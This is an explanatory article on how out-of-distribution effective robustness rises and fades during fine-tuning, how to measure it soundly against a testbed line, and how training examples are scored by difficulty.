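# Training on hard examples and final accuracy in fine-tuning for robustness

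## What happens to robustness during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. It improves the model's ordinary accuracy, meaning its accuracy on new data of the same kind as that dataset. The model will usually make more mistakes on data gathered differently, such as with other cameras or in other places. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found that the size of this gap depends on the choice of training examples. When they fine-tuned an image classifier on only the hardest examples in a dataset, its accuracy on differently gathered images was higher than its ordinary accuracy predicted, but its ordinary accuracy ended lower than after training on randomly chosen examples. They also tried schedules that changed the difficulty of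 the examples during training, but none combined the extra robustness with the higher ordinary accuracy.

During fine-tuning, a pre-trained model gains robustness for a while and then loses most or all of it before training ends, even when it trains on the whole dataset rather than only on hard examples.

### Fine-tuning and shifted test data

Developers with a small dataset usually pre-train a network on a large, general dataset, or download a pre-trained one, and then continue training it on the small dataset. In the journal version of their paper, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) distinguish end-to-end fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, from last-layer fine-tuning, which updates only the final layer.

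In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on test data collected the same way as the fine-tuning data, and "final accuracy" is ID accuracy at the end of training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on test data collected differently. The abstract of a workshop talk, *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, lists self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and poverty mapping as uses where high ID accuracy is not enough.

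Researchers can build a test set with a synthetic shift by adding noise or blur to existing images, or one with a natural shift by collecting unmodified images in a new way. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. Andreassen and colleagues therefore used only natural shifts, in the following pairs.

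CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built its shifted counterpart, CIFAR-10.1, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* They drew about 2,000 new images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, matching the mix of search keywords within each class and following the original labelling rules. They were trying to reproduce the original test set, but accuracy still fell by 4 to 10 points. Widely used networks dropped from about 93% on the old images to about 85% on the new ones.

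ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by collecting 10,000 new images from Flickr with the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, and the best model fell from 83% to 72%. They could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images in their candidate pool, so they attribute the drop to slightly harder images. This matters for interpreting gains from training on hard examples on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2, because the shift in these two sets may be largely a shift in difficulty.

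The other two datasets paired with ImageNet look much less like it. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of the same name, with 50,000 photographs crowdsourced under controls for the usual biases of image collections, and reported a 40–45% drop in performance. ImageNet-R, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020), contains 30,000 artistic renditions, including cartoons, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. When researchers pair ImageNet with either dataset, they compute ID accuracy only over the classes the two share.

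### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Ranking models by OOD accuracy alone mixes their accuracy on the standard test with how much accuracy they lose under the shift. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second has higher OOD accuracy but loses 14 points under the shift, while the first loses 5.

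Effective robustness (ER) is the number of percentage points by which a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy exceeds what its in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts. The prediction comes from a testbed of ordinary models, across which ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy very closely. On ImageNetV2 the fit is almost perfect. Few fully trained models have much ER. Among the accurate models that Taori and colleagues tested on newly collected datasets, the main exceptions had trained on far more data than ImageNet, and they gained only 1 to 2 points. Extra data did not guarantee a gain, since one network trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the prediction.

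### The rise and the fall

Andreassen and colleagues took six networks pre-trained on ImageNet, from the old AlexNet to the larger Wide-ResNet-50-2, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, and measured ER on CIFAR-10.1 after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They did the same on ImageNet with Big Transfer (BiT) networks, which Google had pre-trained on JFT, its internal collection of 300 million images.

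In both settings, ER started near zero, rose to a peak and then declined. By convergence it had almost disappeared on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. The paper says it "vanishes", which is a little strong because an appendix reports about 1 point of ER for the largest BiT network after convergence. The same architectures showed almost no ER at any stage when trained from random weights. Changing the learning rate or the loss function made little difference to the pattern.

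The effect of fine-tuning on ER depended on the test set. A single BiT network, fine-tuned once on ImageNet, lost its ER on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, and Andreassen and colleagues say they do not know why. The journal version adds this to its list of main findings. The full disappearance of ER was observed on the two replication test sets, so a developer who expects a larger shift in use should not assume that it will happen there too.

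The iWildCam camera-trap dataset is another exception. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, fine-tuned ImageNet-pre-trained networks on it to identify 182 animal species. The OOD images came from cameras absent from the training set. They saw no rise and fall in robustness over 12 epochs. However, they measured robustness against the trend line of other pre-trained models, which already lies above the line for models trained from scratch, so the advantage of pre-training seems to persist through fine-tuning on this dataset.

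ID and OOD accuracy both keep rising while ER falls, but OOD accuracy rises more slowly than the testbed line predicts. Stopping at peak ER would therefore sacrifice a lot of accuracy. In the paper's ranking of models by ImageNet accuracy, the largest BiT network is below AlexNet (56.5%) at its peak ER and near the top at convergence, among models that score about 82.5%.

Part of the peak comes from how ER is defined. A model that lost no accuracy under the shift would have an ER equal to the gap between its ID accuracy and the testbed's prediction, and that gap is widest at middling accuracies. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fit for CIFAR-10 predicts that a model with 60% ID accuracy will score about 47% on CIFAR-10.1, a gap of 13 points. At 98%, it predicts about 94%, a gap of 4 points. When they plotted ER as a share of this gap, the peak disappeared and the curves mostly declined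 from the start. The loss of robustness remains after this correction, but the early gain looks less impressive. On ImageNetV2, the shrinking gap explains little of the loss, because their fit gives a gap of about 12 points at 50% accuracy and more than 10 at 82.5%.

### Why it might fade

Fine-tuning may reduce robustness through forgetting, the loss of accuracy on the pre-training data or earlier tasks. Andreassen and colleagues tested this with a replay buffer, which mixes pre-training images back into the fine-tuning data. Without the buffer, a ResNet-18 that had reached 92% on CIFAR-10 dropped from 69% to 39% on ImageNet. With the buffer, the network finished at 63% on ImageNet but retained no more ER on CIFAR-10.1 than it did without the buffer. Maintaining accuracy on the pre-training task therefore does not seem to be enough to preserve ER.

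Fine-tuning may also reduce robustness by damaging the features inside the network. Kumar et al. (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proved that full fine-tuning can distort the lower layers while the new final layer is still learning, which raises OOD error. More recently, *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) lists closeness to the pre-trained weights among three conditions for robust fine-tuning. But Andreassen and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they trained only the last layer, where the features cannot change. Distortion may well worsen the fall in end-to-end fine-tuning, but it cannot fully explain it.

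A related kind of fading also occurs without pre-training. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that the early layers of networks trained from scratch respond most stably to corrupted images near the start of training. Freezing those layers early raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 42.5%. They did not measure ER and mainly tested synthetic corruptions, so the result does not conflict with the absence of ER in randomly initialised models.

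### What pre-training contributes

Bigger networks and networks pre-trained on more data reached higher peak robustness. With one BiT architecture pre-trained on between 1.28 million and 128 million JFT images, the peak on CIFAR-10.1 rose up to 32 million images and then levelled off, perhaps because every run had the same number of training steps. Moving from ImageNet to the larger ImageNet-21k and then to JFT also raised the peak, except for the smallest BiT network, which did best with the smallest dataset.

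An intermediate round of training can remove some of the benefit of pre-training. Networks that went from ImageNet-21k straight to CIFAR-10 peaked about 1 point higher than networks that trained on ordinary ImageNet in between. Anyone fine-tuning a downloaded model should check whether it has already had this intermediate training.

Andreassen and colleagues credit both the size and the diversity of the pre-training data, but ImageNet, ImageNet-21k and JFT differ in both. Ramanujan and colleagues separated the two on iWildCam and found that quantity mattered most. Even 25,000 pre-training images gave a clear gain over training from scratch. Drawing each class from up to three times as many subclasses, with the total number of images fixed, had no effect. The evidence therefore supports quantity fairly well but diversity only weakly, at least for supervised image classifiers.

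A model can also have high ER without fine-tuning. The best-known example in 2021 was CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on paired images and text, which can classify ImageNet pictures "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet. Andreassen and colleagues matched CLIP's zero-shot ER with a BiT network by mapping JFT classes onto ImageNet classes, although the network's ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. After they trained a final layer for CLIP on ImageNet, its ER was close to zero.

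### Robustness at high accuracy

ER is useful only when the model is also accurate. A model with 50% ID accuracy and several points of ER still gets more images wrong on both test sets than an ordinary model with 80% ID accuracy. Among the most accurate models, each point of ER is a point of OOD accuracy beyond what ordinary models with the same ID accuracy reach. There is much room for improvement, since the best ImageNet model in the 2019 replication lost 11 points to a distribution shift that the researchers had tried to avoid.

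Effectively robust models also make different mistakes. Every model in the ImageNet testbed failed on the same 4.8% of the test images, but the most accurate effectively robust model classified about 10% of these correctly. Andreassen and colleagues looked through those 237 correctly classified images, which came from 198 classes, and found no pattern. They suggest that effectively robust models have a different scale of difficulty from ordinary ones. If so, how hard an example is depends partly on the models used to score it, which complicates choosing training examples by difficulty.

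None of the remedies in the 2021 paper kept effective robustness high at high accuracy. Soon afterwards, *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) did better by averaging the weights of a zero-shot model with those of its fine-tuned version. CLIP-style models can therefore combine high effective robustness with high accuracy through a method that does not use example difficulty.

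Anyone who takes the difficulty route has several decisions to make, and the 2021 experiments settled each of them in one particular way:

- How to measure the gain. Andreassen and colleagues used ER on CIFAR-10.1.
- How to score difficulty. They used the C-score, a published rating of each training image.
- Which examples to select. They compared the 5,000 hardest with the 5,000 easiest and 5,000 at random.
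- How much weight each example gets in the loss. They gave every selected example the same weight.
- In what order to train. They tried fixed subsets, a gradual removal of easy examples, and late switches to hard ones.

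## Measuring effective robustness when accuracy also changes

Training on hard examples tends to raise effective robustness (ER) and lower in-distribution (ID) accuracy in the same run. The result is hard to judge because ER depends on ID accuracy, and some ways of losing ID accuracy raise ER even though the model gets worse on both the ID and out-of-distribution test sets.

### Calculating effective robustness

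The calculation starts with a testbed of ordinary models and their accuracies on both test sets. Taori and colleagues fitted their baseline to 78 standard ImageNet models. They left out every model that used a robustness technique or extra training data, because the baseline would then have included some of the robustness they were looking for. The testbed also needs models with low accuracy, since a network passes through low accuracies early in fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues used the models from the two replication studies and added a few weak ones from scikit-learn, a library of classical machine-learning methods.

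The two accuracies follow a slight curve when plotted directly. The curve straightens after a logit transform, logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a straight line through the raw accuracies had an R² (the share of the variation the line explains) of 0.981. R² rose to 0.998 with the logit and 0.996 with the probit, a similar transform based on the normal distribution.

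An ordinary linear regression on the transformed accuracies then gives a slope and an intercept. For CIFAR-10 the published fit is:

predicted OOD accuracy = logit⁻¹(0.8318 × logit(ID accuracy) − 0.4736)

ER = OOD accuracy − predicted OOD accuracy

A model with 95% ID accuracy has a logit of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.944. Multiplying by the slope and adding the intercept gives 1.976, which transforms back to a predicted CIFAR-10.1 accuracy of 87.8%. If the model actually scores 89%, its ER is 1.2 points. At 80% ID accuracy, the same formula predicts 66.4%. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the slope is 0.9225 and the intercept is −0.4896.

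A developer with a different dataset needs a new line, but collecting a testbed for it may take less work than it sounds. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared 1,060 models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 and found an R² of 0.995 after a probit transform. They then varied one thing at a time, using CIFAR-10.2, another replication of the test set. Different model sizes and optimisers, checkpoints from every epoch, and random subsets of 1% to 80% of the training data all gave points on the same line. Where this holds, a few dozen training runs from random weights, some short and some on little data, should be enough to fit a baseline.

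Training on a smaller random subset lowers ID accuracy but does not, by itself, produce ER. So if a model trained from scratch on 5,000 hard images lies above the line, the small number of images is probably not the reason.

### The ceiling on effective robustness

A model reaches the ceiling on ER when it loses no accuracy under the shift. This ceiling peaks at about 14.3 points near 72% ID accuracy, then falls to 13.6 points at 80%, 7.2 points at 95%, and 2.4 points at 99%.

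The formula allows a model to score higher on the shifted set than on the original. But equal accuracy is a sensible target, because people do about equally well on the original and the replicated images, as Miller and colleagues note for CIFAR-10.

At 95% accuracy, an ER of 5 points would therefore remove more than two thirds of the loss that the testbed predicts, but at 80% it would remove a little over a third. Less accurate models will tend to look better in a table that lists only ER.

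### Raising effective robustness by guessing

The ceiling matters largely because it is harder to reach at some accuracies than at others. A less accurate model can gain ER with no special effort. In an appendix, Andreassen and colleagues describe a "mixed classifier", which uses a weak model's prediction for each image with some fixed probability and a strong model's prediction otherwise. Its accuracy on each test set is a weighted average of the two models' accuracies, so varying the probability traces out a straight line between them. The testbed's curve lies below that line, so the mixed classifiers have positive ER.

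Random guessing will do as the weak model. Start with a CIFAR-10 model that has 95% ID accuracy, 87.8% OOD accuracy and no ER. On about 18% of images (17.6%, to be exact), discard its answer and pick one of the ten classes at random, which is right a tenth of the time:

- ID accuracy falls to 0.824 × 95 + 0.176 × 10 = 80%.
- OOD accuracy falls to 0.824 × 87.8 + 0.176 × 10 = 74.1%.
- The line predicts 66.4% at 80% ID accuracy, so ER rises from zero to 7.7 points.

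The model now makes more mistakes on both test sets, so nobody would deploy it in place of the original. The table shows how its ER grows with more guessing. The last column is ER as a share of the ceiling.

| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Ceiling on ER | OOD accuracy with guessing | ER with guessing | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.8% | 7.2 | 87.8% | 0 | 0% |
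| 90% | 79.5% | 10.5 | 83.2% | 3.8 | 36% |
| 80% | 66.4% | 13.6 | 74.1% | 7.7 | 57% |
| 70% | 55.8% | 14.2 | 64.9% | 9.2 | 64% |

The reason seems to be which images each model gets wrong. Ordinary models largely agree on which images are easy, and weaker ones mostly get the hard ones wrong. If the shifted test set has more hard images, weaker models lose extra accuracy there, and the line includes that loss. Guessing lowers accuracy on easy and hard images alike, so a model that guesses does better on the shifted set than an ordinary model with 80% ID accuracy.

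A network trained only on hard examples might lose accuracy mainly on easy images. Its ER would then rise without any improvement in the features it uses, as it can for a network that guesses at random. So a higher ER with lower ID accuracy is not a success in itself.

### Checks for a real gain

The simplest check is to report OOD accuracy next to ER. Taori and colleagues define relative robustness as a model's OOD accuracy with the intervention minus its OOD accuracy without it, and they ask for both ER and relative robustness to be positive. For the guessing model, relative robustness is −13.7 points.

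Real interventions fail this check too. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to cause errors) on sets of nearly identical video frames. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, these networks had a high average ER of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points because the plain networks were more accurate on the shifted data.

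It also helps to compare models at equal ID accuracy. If a run on hard examples ends at 80%, the natural comparison is a checkpoint of an ordinary fine-tuning run from the same pre-trained weights, taken when it passes 80%. Using the testbed line instead would attribute to the hard examples ER that pre-trained networks have anyway in the middle of fine-tuning. A second control, trained on a random subset of the same size, separates the effect of difficulty from that of having fewer examples.

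The share of the gap closed, ER / (ID accuracy − predicted OOD accuracy), corrects for the ceiling. But the guessing model closes 57% of the gap at 80% ID accuracy, so a large share doesn't prove a real gain either. The measure is useful for following one run over time or comparing models with similar accuracies, but much less useful when one of the models has lost 15 points of accuracy.

A stricter test is to require the model to beat the mixing line. With ten classes, and a reference model that scores R on the ID test and S on the OOD test, the OOD accuracy to beat at an ID accuracy of x is:

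10 + (x − 10) × (S − 10) / (R − 10)

For other tasks, the 10 becomes 100 divided by the number of classes. The reference should be the best ordinary alternative, usually the same network fine-tuned on all the data. A better reference raises the OOD accuracy a model has to beat. At 80% ID accuracy, a model has to beat 74.1% if the reference lies on the testbed line at 95% ID accuracy, and 76.9% if it lies on the line at 98%.

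A model above the mixing line but below the reference in OOD accuracy has learned something that random guessing cannot reproduce. This is interesting for research, and the model might be useful in an ensemble because it makes different mistakes, but on its own it is a worse choice than the reference. If a model has higher OOD accuracy but lower ID accuracy than the reference, the choice depends on how much of the data will be shifted in use. A model that gains 1 point on shifted data and loses 5 on ordinary data breaks even when five sixths of the data are shifted.

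### Sampling error

CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so the standard error at 88% accuracy is 0.73 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points. The ID test set has 10,000 images but still adds uncertainty, because near 95% ID accuracy each point changes the predicted CIFAR-10.1 accuracy by almost 2 points. Together, the two sources give ER an interval of about ±1.6 points at 95% ID accuracy and ±2.3 at 80%. These intervals are somewhat too wide, because the testbed models were evaluated on the same two test sets and any sampling error shared by all models cancels out. Even so, a single measurement of 1 point of ER on CIFAR-10.1 is weak evidence.

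Andreassen and colleagues treat effective robustness as significant when it exceeds the 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals (standard exact intervals for a proportion) of the testbed models. They average most results over five runs, which reduces the noise from training. But every run is evaluated on the same 2,000 images, so the spread between runs understates the total uncertainty.

Testing two models on the same images allows a more precise comparison, because only the images that just one model gets right affect the difference. If there are 100 such images out of 2,000, the interval for the difference in OOD accuracy is about ±1 point, compared with about ±2 if the two scores are treated as independent. This is another reason to compare a run on hard examples directly with a control.

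The highest ER among 100 noisy checkpoints will usually be above the true peak, so a control run's peak needs to be selected the same way. Andreassen and colleagues did this in their comparison with random weights by plotting the randomly initialised network with the highest peak.

Taori and colleagues estimated the line's uncertainty by resampling the testbed models with replacement and refitting the line 1,000 times. The resulting band covers uncertainty in the line's position but not the scatter of individual models around it. On ImageNetV2, where R² rounds to 1.00, two standard networks with no robustness technique, GoogLeNet and Wide ResNet-101, have ERs of +1.0 and −0.9. A 1-point gain on ImageNetV2 is therefore within the ordinary variation between architectures.

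### Dependence on the testbed

A model's ER depends on the testbed, because a different testbed gives a different line. The choice of testbed matters most when the models have different training data, as pre-trained and randomly initialised networks do.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, demonstrated this by testing models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, with ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet models did when the ID test set was held-out YFCC images. In each case, the models whose training data did not match the ID test set scored lower on it, which lowered their predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 and made them look more robust.

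Their remedy is to control for both ID accuracies at once, by fitting a plane instead of a line:

predicted OOD accuracy = logit⁻¹(w₁ × logit(accuracy on test 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on test 2) + b)

They tried this on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or mixtures of the two. With two ID tests instead of one, the average ER of the ImageNet models fell from 3.9 points to 0.6 on CIFAR-10.2 and from 1.1 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10.1. The models trained only on CIFAR-10 had an average ER of −1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1 with one ID test. These were ordinary CIFAR-10 models, and their average was negative because the testbed also contained the other two groups.

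An ImageNet network partway through fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 has been trained on data from both sources, so part of its temporary ER may reflect the mismatch that Shi and colleagues describe. They did not follow models through fine-tuning, and the correction on CIFAR-10.1 is only about a point, so the mismatch is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fitting the plane also requires many more models, including some trained on mixtures. For two fine-tuning runs from the same pre-trained weights, comparing them at equal ID accuracy takes less work and avoids most of the problem.

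### When there is no reliable line

ER assumes that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy for ordinary models, which is not always true. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, Miller and colleagues trained models that all had about 95% ID accuracy, but their accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Any ER calculated there would mostly reflect random variation between models. On iWildCam, where pre-trained networks follow their own trend line, even the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) used in fine-tuning seemed to affect the trend.

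Miller and colleagues give a simple model of when to expect a line. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in a high-dimensional space. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and moves their centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, the probit of OOD accuracy is close to α/γ times the probit of ID accuracy, and the deviation shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Pre-training data that contains information about the shift can break this assumption, which would put a model above the line. The line can also disappear if someone designs the shift with knowledge of the models.

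Selecting test images by difficulty can bend the line relating standard accuracy to accuracy on the shifted test set. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among stronger models each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so they had to fit the two ranges separately. Anyone who builds a shifted test set from a model's past failures should expect a similar bend and should not calculate effective robustness from a single line.

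Label noise is another threat, and it matters for hard examples because mislabelled images often look hard. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy labels together with irrelevant "nuisance" features can make the correlation negative, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped relation instead of a line when the training data contain misleading shortcuts.

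More recent work criticises how researchers assess the trend. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting OOD accuracy, includes cases in which a few outliers produce a high R² without a strong linear relation. It favours Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. For ER, the line's typical error in points is more useful than either measure. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the single line for CIFAR-10.1 had an R² of 0.996, but its predictions were off by 1.07 points on average. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which studies tabular data, warns that accuracy may be too insensitive when a shift also changes the balance of classes. It uses the macro F1 score instead, which counts every class equally.

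A single OOD accuracy can also hide gains in some conditions and losses in others. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method meant to learn features that have the same relation to the label in every environment, on a text classification task where an actor cue correlated with the label in training. Ordinary training scored 87.0% where the cue still agreed with the label, 75.9% on clean text and 57.4% where the cue pointed to the wrong label. IRM scored 72.6%, 71.6% and 67.1%. Ordinary training's average over the three conditions is 3 points higher, although it scored almost 10 points lower where the cue was misleading.

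A gain on one shifted set may also fail to appear on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) proposes a way to test this for language models. It takes many checkpoints, removes the part of each OOD score that ID performance predicts, and correlates the remainder, which is close to ER, between pairs of OOD test sets. A developer with several shifted test sets can do the same with the checkpoints of a fine-tuning run, using a separate baseline for each set.

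## Scoring how hard a training example is

Andreassen and colleagues picked their hard images with the C-score, which other researchers had already calculated for every training image in CIFAR-10. A developer with a new dataset has no precomputed scores and must choose among many scoring methods. There is no universally accepted definition of difficulty, according to *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of training data for language models. Most of the scores used for image classifiers rank examples in a broadly similar order, but the amount of compute they need varies much more. They also tend to rank mislabeled examples as hard.

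### The C-score

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, defined the C-score, or consistency score, as the accuracy that models reach on an example when they train without it:

C-score(x, y) = average over n of P(a model trained on n other examples predicts y for x)

A low C-score means a hard example. The score is an average over training sets of different sizes, because most examples look equally hard when the training set is very small and equally easy when it is large.

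Following the definition literally on CIFAR-10 would require training more than 2 trillion models. Jiang and colleagues instead trained 18,000 models, 2,000 at each of nine subset sizes from 10% to 90% of the data, and used each model to score all the images outside its subset. For ImageNet they trained only 2,000 models, all at a single subset size. The lowest-scoring images included likely labelling errors, pictures that people would also struggle to identify, and unusual cases such as a fallen bottle. Models sometimes did worse than chance on these images, even when trained on 90% of the data.

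Few developers could compute C-scores themselves, but published scores cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Some data loaders put the CIFAR images in a different order, so the score files include labels that developers can use to check the match. For other datasets, a substitute that takes less compute is the probability that a single network gives to the correct label, averaged from the start of training. Its rank correlation with the C-score reached about 0.9 on CIFAR-10.

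### Scores from a training run

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a network classifies a training example correctly and then gets it wrong the next time it comes up. These "forgetting events" happen within a single task, so they are different from the loss of pre-training abilities. Counting them adds little computation to an ordinary training run. On CIFAR-10, 31% of the images had no forgetting events in any of five runs, and these were mostly obvious pictures, such as a plane in a clear sky. The hardest examples, which the network never learns, would also have a count of zero, so Toneva and colleagues give them an infinite count.

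The EL2N score needs only the first few epochs. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, defined it as the length of the error vector, averaged over several runs:

EL2N(x, y) = average of ‖p − y‖₂

Here p lists the predicted class probabilities, and y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct, the error vector p − y is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and its length is 0.37. The length is at most about 1.41, which it reaches when the network is certain of a wrong class. Paul and colleagues averaged the scores from ten runs because scores from a single network worked less well. Ten runs of 20 epochs take as much compute as one run of 200. Fine-tuning runs all start from the same pre-trained weights, so averaging probably removes less of the scores' dependence on a particular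 network.

Dataset cartography takes two numbers from a single run. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, and recorded the probability pₑ of each example's label after every epoch e. Over E epochs, they calculated:

confidence μ = (1/E) × Σ pₑ

variability σ = √((1/E) × Σ (pₑ − μ)²)

Examples with high confidence and low variability are "easy to learn", and those with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn". Examples with high variability are "ambiguous". These categories have no fixed boundaries. Swayamdipta and colleagues built training subsets by ranking the examples and taking a third of the dataset. Training on the most ambiguous third gave the best out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

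The table works through four invented examples from a task with two classes, where a probability above 0.5 counts as correct.

| Example | Probability of the label, epochs 1–5 | Confidence | Variability | Region | Forgetting events | EL2N at epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy | 0 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.23 | Ambiguous | 1 | 0.42 |
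| C | 0.10, 0.15, 0.55, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.35 | Ambiguous | 0 | 1.20 |
| D | 0.05, 0.04, 0.08, 0.06, 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 | Hard | Never learned | 1.36 |

The scores disagree most about C, which the network learns late but steadily. Cartography groups it with B, on which the network keeps changing its answer. The forgetting count groups it with A, and EL2N at epoch 2 puts it close to D. By epoch 5, C's EL2N would be 0.07 and it would look easy. "Ambiguous" here describes the network's behaviour during training, not whether a person would find the example unclear.

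A developer who plans to test training on hard examples needs an ordinary fine-tuning run on all the data as a control. Saving the label probabilities during that run makes it possible to calculate confidence, variability and an approximate forgetting count with almost no extra compute. If the run lasts only two or three epochs, it makes sense to save the probabilities several times per epoch.

A common related score, the area under the margin (AUM), is the gap between the network's output for the labelled class and its largest output for any other class, averaged over training. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the DUAL score, which multiplies (1 − confidence) by variability within a sliding window of epochs, then averages over the windows. It gives high scores to examples like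 C and can be computed well before training ends. On the CIFAR datasets, this cut computing time to about 15% of what earlier methods needed.

### Scores from existing models

Scoring an example by the pre-trained model's loss on it requires no further training. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, calculated this loss for every example before fine-tuning began. For a classifier, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11 and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. Of the scores here, this most directly measures what the starting model cannot yet do. However, an image classifier pre-trained on other classes has no output for the new labels, so it first needs a zero-shot classifier or a briefly trained final layer.

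For language models, the loss is usually an average over the words or word pieces of the answer. Perplexity, the exponential of this average, is also common, though some researchers calculate it on the input instead. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) classifies input perplexity as "task-agnostic" because it reflects how predictable the text is to the pre-trained model. An oddly worded question may have high input perplexity but still be easy to answer.

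When a program can check the answers, researchers often score a question's difficulty by sampling several answers from a model and measuring the share that are correct. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses success rates from 32 answers per question. With 32 answers, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for a question that the model solves half the time. A question with no correct answers in 32 attempts could have a true success rate of up to 9%.

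Those 32 answers came from a model with 72 billion parameters, so the rates may be a poor guide to what is hard for a much smaller model. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) uses the base model's own success to choose training questions for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. This is generally better because it measures difficulty for the model being trained.

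Item Response Theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, combines answers from many models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used its simplest form, the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and a fitting procedure estimates both together. A model with θ = 1 answers a question with β = 1 correctly half the time, and a question with β = 3 about 12% of the time. Kordi and colleagues used published answers from more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. If every model answers every question, Rasch ranks the questions in the same order as the share of models that fail them. The formula is more useful when different models have answered different questions. A private training set has no published answers, so using IRT there would take a lot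 of compute.

### What makes an example hard

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, divide hard examples into mislabelled examples, outliers and atypical examples. For fine-tuning it helps to divide them further, because the right treatment differs:

- **Mislabelled:** a picture of a car with the label "truck". Correct it or remove it.
- **Outlier:** a photograph of a dog in a set of handwritten digits. Remove it.
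- **Atypical:** the fallen bottle. The label is right, and more examples like it would help.
- **Ambiguous:** an object too blurred to identify, or a question with two defensible answers. Relabelling may not settle it.
- **Rare group:** an ordinary example of a group that has few members in the training data. Keep it.
- **Demanding:** a clear and correctly labelled example that needs a fine distinction or many steps of reasoning. This is usually what people hope to select.

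Seedat and colleagues introduced eight kinds of hardness into datasets and tested how well 13 scores detected the affected examples, in more than 14,000 experimental setups. Scores based on the model's confidence during training, including cartography and AUM, did best overall. All the scores became less reliable as the share of hard examples grew, and none can show which kind of hardness a dataset contains.

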